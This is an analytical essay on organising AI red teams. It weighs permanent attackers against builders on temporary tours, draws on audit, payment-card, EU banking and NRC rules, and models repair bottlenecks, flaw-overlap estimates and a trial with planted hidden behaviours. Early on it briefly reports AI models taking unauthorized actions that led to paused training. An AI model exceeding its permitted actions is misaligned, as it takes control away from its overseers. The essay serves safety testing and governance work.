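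Anthropic paused some training anyway that summer, after two incidents with its models. For several weeks it stopped using higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that most of this training has resumed, but that some environments will stay paused until staff have reviewed them. Companies can therefore act on safety findings without a binding promise to do so. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, welcomed the pauses at both companies but told Nolan that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

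### Builders who changed jobs

Anthropic has also moved many builders, but into defence and repair rather than the red team. Starting in April 2026, it transferred about 150 product engineers to security work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the engineers joined the security, reliability and privacy teams, that researchers who normally do pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) took on safeguard and security work, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its previous work.

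This is close to a tour, because builders left their usual jobs for a limited time and expected to return. But their return depended on results rather than a date. An engineer on a six-month tour can leave with the work half done, while one who must stay until the system is secure has a good reason to finish, but also a reason to argue that it is already secure.

Letting staff return from a rotation once a security goal is met suits defenders better than attackers. If a security engineer can return once everyone uses stronger logins, somebody else can check that they do. But a red teamer who can return once no serious flaws remain has an incentive to stop finding them. A red team should therefore set fixed return dates or make return depend on completed work, such as a list of attacks tried and written up.

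Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company reassigned more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models) to alignment projects. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

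Those employees' move will look like a tour if they return to their old teams after pretraining begins, but it will be a permanent transfer if they stay in alignment. OpenAI also redirected staff to security, safety and alignment during its own pause. By contrast, when it broke up its mission alignment team, which promoted the company's stated mission, it transferred all seven members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. That was a reorganisation, and nothing suggests a return was planned.

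The large transfers suggest a way to get more flaws fixed that doesn't depend on influence. Managers can accept a report completely and still leave the flaw in place because their engineers are busy. Over any period,

A ≤ repairs the company can make / honest reports it receives

As a hypothetical example, suppose a red team reports 50 serious flaws each quarter, and ten engineers can repair 40 of them, four each. Two more people would add six reports a quarter if they joined the red team, or eight repairs if they joined the engineers.

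| Staffing change | Honest reports | Repairs possible | Highest possible A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Two repair engineers join the red team | 56 | 32 | 57% |
| Two engineers who build new features join the red team | 56 | 40 | 71% |
| Two engineers who build new features join the repair engineers | 50 | 48 | 96% |

Taking the visitors from the repair engineers leaves eight more flaws in the product each quarter, even though the red team finds more. Taking them from work on new features avoids this, but the company still can't repair more than 40 flaws. It would benefit only by choosing the worst 40 from a longer list, which could be valuable if the extra reports include something very serious. When repairs are the bottleneck, a company should usually do as Anthropic did and move feature builders into repair.

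The bottleneck is probably different for flaws in a model's behaviour. One change to the training data may fix 20 reported jailbreaks at once, or nobody may know how to fix any of them. Extra engineers help little in the second case. The attackers' influence matters most then, because the company has to decide whether to launch with the flaws.

*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei has also proposed that legislation provide for outside evaluators with access like an employee's. These evaluators would work beside the builders without planning to join them. They might have less influence than a colleague at first, but the audit experiments suggest that managers respond mainly to perceived ability, and outsiders can also earn a reputation for ability.

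Anthropic could use its own transfers to test whether a temporary move changes how builders respond to findings. Once the 150 engineers return to their usual jobs, it could compare how quickly they and similar colleagues who never moved fix equally severe flaws. The comparison should include repair times from before April, because managers may have chosen engineers who already cared about security. If only the returning engineers became faster, that would be the first direct evidence from an AI company that time away from building makes people act on what attackers find.

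## How to combine a permanent red team with temporary members

A company can keep a permanent core of attackers who lead the search for flaws and sign the findings, and add builders for limited periods. The core preserves the team's skill when the builders leave, and its members have no old team to rejoin. The builders bring recent knowledge of the system and later apply what they learned about attacks to their own work.

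Much depends on details such as what temporary members may test and who decides their pay. Auditors, banks, card companies and nuclear regulators have faced similar choices and written rules about them. These rules are good evidence of what experienced people think is prudent, but weaker evidence of what works, because a rule can last for decades without anyone testing it.

### Who leads the team

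The head of the red team should be permanent, because the head has far more power than a temporary member to direct the team's search. In audit departments, steady leadership also reduced the harm that rotation seemed to do.

Finance staff sometimes take a turn as head of internal audit. According to FM magazine, Richard Chambers of the Institute of Internal Auditors praised some of them in 2013 for their fresh perspective, but wanted safeguards. He said the audit committee should help choose and evaluate the person, the posting should last at least five years, and its terms should discourage a return to the person's old department.

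A five-year posting with no return to building suits the head of the red team, whose main job is to protect the team's judgment. It would be too long for temporary members, who are brought in for their knowledge of the current system, because a builder who has been away for five years knows little about it.

A permanent member should also check the evidence for each finding and sign the report, so that someone who isn't going back to the builders is accountable for the severity rating. The temporary member will sometimes understand a flaw better than the permanent members do, so the report should give both ratings when they differ.

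### What a visitor may test

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) include a cooling-off period for auditors, who must not assess specific activities they used to be responsible for. If they give assurance (a formal assessment of how well something works) on an activity they were responsible for within the previous 12 months, the standards presume that their objectivity is impaired. The standards also warn that past experience can lead auditors to assume things they should check.

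The rules for auditors are less strict about advice. An auditor may advise on an activity that he or she used to run, after disclosing the connection to whoever asked for the advice. A red team could also separate advising from testing. An engineer who built a filter for cybersecurity requests could tell the permanent members which cases had worried the builders, then leave the attack and the rating to somebody else. The company would then be able to use much of the knowledge that otherwise goes unused during a cooling-off period.

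A twelve-month ban on testing one's own work is awkward for an AI company. Temporary members who stay a year or less can't test their latest work at any point in their tour. But the ban may also end too soon, because a filter can stay in use for three years and its author may still trust it too much. A company could instead bar people from testing any part of a system that still contains their work.

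The 12-month presumption also covers only past jobs. It would not apply to a visitor who never worked on a safeguard but will join its team next month, although the standards' general ban on conflicts of interest might. A red team needs an explicit rule that nobody tests the work of a team they expect to join.

The payment-card industry defines independence by department instead of by time. Its current rule, reproduced in WithPCI's *11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is performed*, requires internal penetration testers to have "organizational independence". According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015), this means that the tester must be separate from the management of the target systems. A visiting builder could formally meet that condition by reporting to the head of the red team during the tour. But the definition doesn't address the main danger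 of rotation, which is that the target's manager might still control the builder's next job.

Under the council's guidance, testers may be qualified because they have developed or maintained the kind of technology being tested, even if they have never tested it. But a firm that assesses a company's compliance with the card rules can't also do its penetration test if the firm helped to install, maintain or support the particular system being tested. The guidance also recommends extra care with people in their first year of penetration testing, which would include most visiting builders.

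For AI, the closest equivalent is voluntary guidance from the US agency NIST, whose *Measure* recommends that regular assessments involve independent assessors, internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, or both. A visiting builder who worked on something else qualifies, but it isn't obvious what "the system" covers. At a company with one main model, few builders may qualify if it covers the whole model and all its safeguards, while nearly all do if it covers only a single filter. The recommendation also doesn't exclude the system's developers, as long as other people take part too.

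NIST suggests that companies use separate testing teams and check whether testers have enough independence, resources and standing. It is now revising the framework behind this guidance, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The White House's requested changes include removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, topics unrelated to who should test a system.

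### How long a tour should last

Suppose that a red team has 12 posts, and that newcomers spend the first two months of each tour learning and find nothing. Permanent staff have already learned the job and never leave. An entirely permanent team then provides

12 × 12 = 144 working months a year

If everyone serves six-month tours instead, each post loses two months twice a year:

12 × (12 − 4) = 96 working months a year

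To match the permanent team, the visitors would have to achieve 50% more in each working month (144 / 96 = 1.5), which is a lot to expect from inside knowledge.

A team with eight permanent members and four visitors on one-year tours provides

(8 × 12) + (4 × 10) = 136 working months a year

Permanent staff in those four posts would provide 48 months of work, and the visitors provide 40. To match the permanent staff, the visitors therefore need to achieve 48 / 40 = 1.2 times as much per month, or 20% more. If softened reports make their findings a tenth less valuable, the figure rises to 48 / (40 × 0.9) = 1.33, or 33% more.

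For any tour length,

required output per working month = L / ((L − q) × (1 − s))

where L is the length of the tour in months, q is the months spent learning, s is the share of value lost in softened reports, and a permanent member's output is 1. The table keeps q at two months.

| Tour length | Extra output needed if reports are candid | Extra output needed if a tenth of the value is lost |
|---|---|---|
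| 3 months | 200% | 233% |
| 6 months | 50% | 67% |
| 1 year | 20% | 33% |
| 2 years | 9% | 21% |

Most of the gain comes from extending tours to a year. A second year helps less, and by then the visitor's knowledge of the system is out of date. Faster training can help as much as a longer tour. If learning took one month, a visitor on a six-month tour would need only 20% extra output to make up for it. A short list of standard attacks and an entry test, like those of the cavalry regiment in the Mojave, might cut learning to a month for routine work.

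The example leaves out the time newcomers take from permanent staff. If each visitor needs a quarter of a permanent member's time for two months, the team loses another two working months a year, and the visitors must produce 25% more instead of 20%. The example also ignores that permanent staff sometimes leave, which narrows the gap. It doesn't count the work that builders would have done in their old jobs, or anything they do better after returning. A company should stagger the tours. If four one-year visitors arrive three months apart, only one is learning at any time.

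From 1997 to September 2025, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let its resident inspectors stay at a nuclear plant for no more than seven years, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025). The limit was meant to keep them objective. The commission knew early on that the limit could have drawbacks. The NRC (1997) reported that its resident inspectors had less experience on average than in the past and that departures had risen in each of the previous four years. The commissioners wanted an analysis of how to balance objectivity against continuity of expertise.

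In September 2025 the NRC raised the limit to ten years. The official memo, *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025), attributes the change to continued difficulty in filling the posts. Inspectors live near their plants, and Hanson (2025) noted in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* that the old limit forced them to move at least every seven years. The NRC (2026) has since made the same change for inspectors at nuclear fuel sites.

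The ten-year limit therefore reflects a shortage of inspectors, not a finding about how long people stay objective. NRC staff concluded that other safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity. But the follow-up study that the commissioners ordered is about recruitment and retention, so it may never test that conclusion.

Resident inspectors work for the regulator and don't expect to rejoin the plant's staff, so the limit on their time at one plant is a better model for the permanent core than for visiting builders. If a core member grew too friendly with one building team, the company could move that person to a different target without losing an experienced attacker. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* also requires inspectors to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. A red teamer could similarly spend a week attacking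 another product.

At fuel sites, a new inspector typically works alongside the departing one for about three months, according to the NRC (2026). A red team could have its temporary members overlap in the same way, though it would pay two people for one post during the overlap.

Whatever limit a company chooses, it should decide in advance who may grant exceptions. In 2024, one set of NRC instructions kept the seven-year maximum while another introduced a flexible process for exceeding it. The inspector general's office found that such inconsistency can damage confidence in the regulator and create the appearance of a conflict of interest. At an AI company, managers will want to extend the tour of a popular temporary member, and builders may like that person partly for being lenient.

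### Who rates the visitor, and what happens afterwards

The head of the red team should write a temporary member's performance review. The Institute of Internal Auditors warns against basing auditors' reviews and pay mainly on the opinions of the managers whose work they examined. Builders can still comment on the temporary member, since a builder who complains that the member exaggerates may be right. The institute likewise suggests asking people who deal with auditors about the auditors' honesty and courage.

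The institute also warns against judging auditors by how many findings they make. Paying for each finding would encourage testers to split one weakness into five reports and to ignore hard targets, although it might also make them less lenient, because they would lose money by keeping quiet. It would be better to judge visitors by which attacks they tried, how well they explained the results, and how closely their severity ratings matched those of an independent second rater.

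These reviews also have to count after the tour ends. If the building side's promotion committee ignores a year of red-team work, the old manager's review is the one that counts for the visitor, regardless of the formal rules.

A guaranteed return helps with recruitment and removes some of the career pressure on visitors, but it also means they know whom they will work with next. A company could guarantee the visitor's grade and pay but not the team, in line with Chambers's advice.

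The builders' managers would probably dislike that arrangement. A manager who may not get an excellent engineer back after a year has a good reason to send somebody else, and the company loses the benefit of having a former attacker on that team. As a compromise, the company could let visitors rejoin their old teams but keep them away from those teams' systems during the tour. The head of the red team should also finish each visitor's performance review before the visitor leaves.

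When the NRC's commissioners extended the limit, they told staff to let inspectors work remotely full-time for up to three years at the end of a tour, so that inspectors could avoid an unnecessary move. The commissioners also told staff to invest in training that prepares inspectors for later jobs.

### Who can change a severity rating

Builders need a way to challenge a rating, because attackers sometimes misunderstand a system or exaggerate. But nobody under pressure to launch should be able to lower a rating alone. The company should keep the original rating and record who changed it and why. A permanent red teamer who didn't do the testing can settle disputes. NIST's *Appendix A* similarly recommends that the people who verify and validate an AI system ideally be different from those who test and evaluate it.

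An investigation at the NRC illustrates the value of such a record. Somebody complained that a supervisor had suppressed violations that inspectors found at nuclear plants. The NRC Office of the Inspector General did not substantiate the complaint. The supervisor had sometimes disagreed with at least one inspector but later accepted or acted on the inspector's view in some of those cases. The NRC had issued one of the disputed violations as an "observation" for the plant's operator to resolve. The operator had not resolved it by the end of the investigation, although the investigators saw no safety concern in it.

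Honest disagreement and suppression can look alike to outsiders, so good records help an accused manager as much as a worried tester. The case also suggests that a red team should check whether builders still repair flaws after managers downgrade their severity.

### How often to bring in outsiders

Temporary and permanent members all work for the same company, so they may share its blind spots. The European Union has addressed this problem for banks and other financial firms. At least every three years, firms that regulators select must undergo a demanding penetration test in which testers attack live systems using real attackers' methods. A firm may use its own staff as testers if the regulator approves and has checked that the firm avoids conflicts of interest. But it must hire external testers for every third test, and the most significant banks must use external testers every time.

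*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) treats a team that mixes internal and external testers as internal, so a firm can't make its team count as external by adding one contractor. An internal team must have a leader and at least two other members, all of whom have worked for the firm or its group's technology provider for the previous 12 months. They don't have to have spent that year attacking systems, so a builder could qualify on the first day of a red-team rotation. However, the firm's policy must include training in how to attack.

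Testing every three years and using outsiders for every third test could leave nine years between external tests. An AI company may replace its main model many times in that time, so it would need to count major releases instead of years.

Two other parts of these rules would suit an AI red team. The people who research likely attackers and propose scenarios must come from outside the firm, even when the testers don't. A red team with visiting builders could ask outsiders to write part of its list of targets, which would take little extra work and help counter assumptions the team shares. The firm must also disclose its use of internal testers in the test report. An AI company's system card could state how many of the testers were visiting builders and which teams they came from.

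The EU rules also bring attackers and defenders together, without anyone changing jobs. The attackers submit their report within four weeks of the end of the attack. Within ten weeks, the two sides replay the attack together, and the firm holds a joint exercise on the weaknesses found. Both sides should have the written reports before the replay begins, so friendly contact at that stage comes too late to soften the findings. The firm then writes a repair plan that gives the cause of each problem, the staff responsible for fixing it and the risk of leaving it unfixed.

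### Estimating how many flaws everyone missed

If an outside team regularly tests the same system as the permanent team, and the two search separately, the company can also estimate how many flaws neither team found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next.

Suppose that a permanent red team finds 40 flaws and an outside firm finds 30, and that 12 flaws appear on both lists. The permanent team found 12 of the outside firm's 30 flaws, or 40%. If those 30 are a fair sample of all the flaws in the system, the permanent team has found about 40% of the total. Its 40 flaws therefore imply a total of about 100:

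total flaws = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

The two teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws between them, so about 42 remain unseen.

This estimate is rough because chance could easily have produced an overlap of 10 or 14 instead of 12, which would have put the number of unseen flaws at 60 or about 30. It is still more informative than a count of findings alone. The published totals for ChatGPT agent can't support such an estimate because they don't show how many flaws more than one group found.

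The method assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a flaw that the first team found than any other flaw. Moving people between the teams breaks this assumption. A tester who switches teams will try many of the same tricks in the same places, even if they never mention an earlier finding. Their colleagues will pick up some of those habits too.

Suppose the system really does have 100 flaws and the teams still find 40 and 30, but shared habits raise the overlap to 20. The estimate becomes

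total flaws = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

The teams have now found 50 different flaws. The company believes that only 10 remain, but 50 do. Managers could easily take the larger overlap as good news, since two teams that keep finding the same flaws seem to have found nearly everything.

The overlap can also rise without any rotation, because some flaws are easy for everyone to find and both teams may use the same automated attack software. But the estimate will be too high if the teams search different parts of the system, or if builders repair one team's findings before the other team starts. Both teams should therefore attack the same unchanged version, with the same scope. The company should also leave out findings by anyone who has worked in both teams, and treat the result as a minimum if the teams have similar backgrounds.

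### A trial with planted flaws

A company could measure F, the chance of finding a flaw, more directly by planting flaws. Taylor's and Sheshadri's teams have trained hidden behaviours into models for other experiments. At the company, a small group that takes no part in the testing would plant different flaws in several copies of a system and rate the severity of each flaw in advance.

The trial would compare a permanent team on its own, a permanent team with visiting builders, and a permanent team with newcomers from outside the company. Comparing the visiting builders with the outsiders is meant to separate the value of inside knowledge from the value of being new. Each team would get the same number of paid months, including the time newcomers spend learning. The company would choose the visiting builders at random from the volunteers, so that the most talented or ambitious didn't all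 end up in one group.

F is then the share of planted flaws that a team finds. The organisers would estimate R, the chance of an honest report, by comparing each tester's severity rating with the one set in advance and searching the logs for flaws that a tester triggered but never reported. They would estimate A, the chance that the company acts, by sending the reports to builders who don't know which flaws are real and stopping the builders once they had committed to a repair.

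The organisers could also test whether visiting builders soften their reports to protect colleagues they expect to rejoin. They would assign half of the visitors, again at random, to attack systems from the team they will rejoin, and the other half to attack systems from elsewhere. If visitors do soften their reports, the two groups' ratings should differ. Letting visitors attack their future team's systems would break any sensible cooling-off rule, so those visitors should test only the trial copies while other people test the real product.

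The trial would have to be large. If visiting builders raise F from 0.5 to 0.6, the organisers would need about 390 searches under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. Here, one search means one team looking for one flaw. Detecting a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 would take fewer than 100. In practice, both numbers would have to be higher, because a team that misses one flaw is likely to miss similar ones. Several companies may have to pool their results.

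Planted flaws could also put builders at an unfair disadvantage. Builders have inside knowledge of accidents that happened while they were working on the system, but planted flaws don't arise that way. The organisers could reduce this problem by restoring real flaws that the company has already repaired. They would have to exclude anyone who remembers the repair, but other builders would still know how that part of the system was developed.

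Testers may also be more candid when they know that somebody will check their ratings, in which case the trial would underestimate how much visitors normally soften their reports. But checking would then be a useful safeguard, and the company could keep planting a few flaws every year.

### Signs that a rotation is going wrong

Until somebody runs such a trial, a company has to look for signs of trouble in its ordinary records. The NRC similarly asks managers to observe each permanent inspector at work at least once a year, if practicable, and to record the inspector's objectivity in the annual performance review. The NRC defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism, so an inspector can fail by being too harsh or too lenient. Managers consider whether the inspector checks the plant's information independently, whether the facts support the findings, and whether the reports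 give a balanced picture of the plant.

Most of these questions would work for a visiting builder. It is a bad sign if the visitor accepts an old colleague's explanation of a strange result without testing it, or if flaws start being fixed through private messages without a report. Some visitors may overcompensate and rate trivial bugs as severe to prove their loyalty to the red team.

The head of the red team should compare each visitor's severity ratings with the second rater's across reports, and check whether the gap is wider for work by the visitor's future colleagues or grows towards the end of the tour. One visitor's record will rarely be enough to establish either pattern. Suppose the two raters disagree about ten flaws, and the visitor gives the lower rating in eight. If both raters were equally likely to give the lower rating, the visitor would still do so in eight or more cases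 about 5% of the time. The company should therefore combine the records of many visitors before it draws conclusions about rotation.

When permanent members of the red team leave, the company may fill their posts with temporary members, until only four of the original eight permanent attackers remain. Those four may then spend more time teaching than attacking. Builders' managers may also call temporary members back to help with a launch, which is when the red team needs them most, or send only the engineers they can easily spare.

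Measures that are easy to collect can miss all of this. The NRC has a yearly metric called "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience", which seems to record whether inspectors gained experience at other sites. It got the worst rating, red, for 2025, but the NRC attributed this to a government shutdown rather than a decline in performance. An inspector can miss a visit and remain objective, or make every visit and still go easy on the plant. Similarly, an AI company would learn little about its visitors' candour by counting completed tours.

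If only one visitor shows the warning signs, the head of the red team can move that person to another target and have a permanent member repeat the tests. If visitors from several building teams show the same signs, the arrangement is more likely to be the cause. The company should then look again at who controls the visitors' reviews and next jobs, and stop sending builders on tours until it has fixed the problem.
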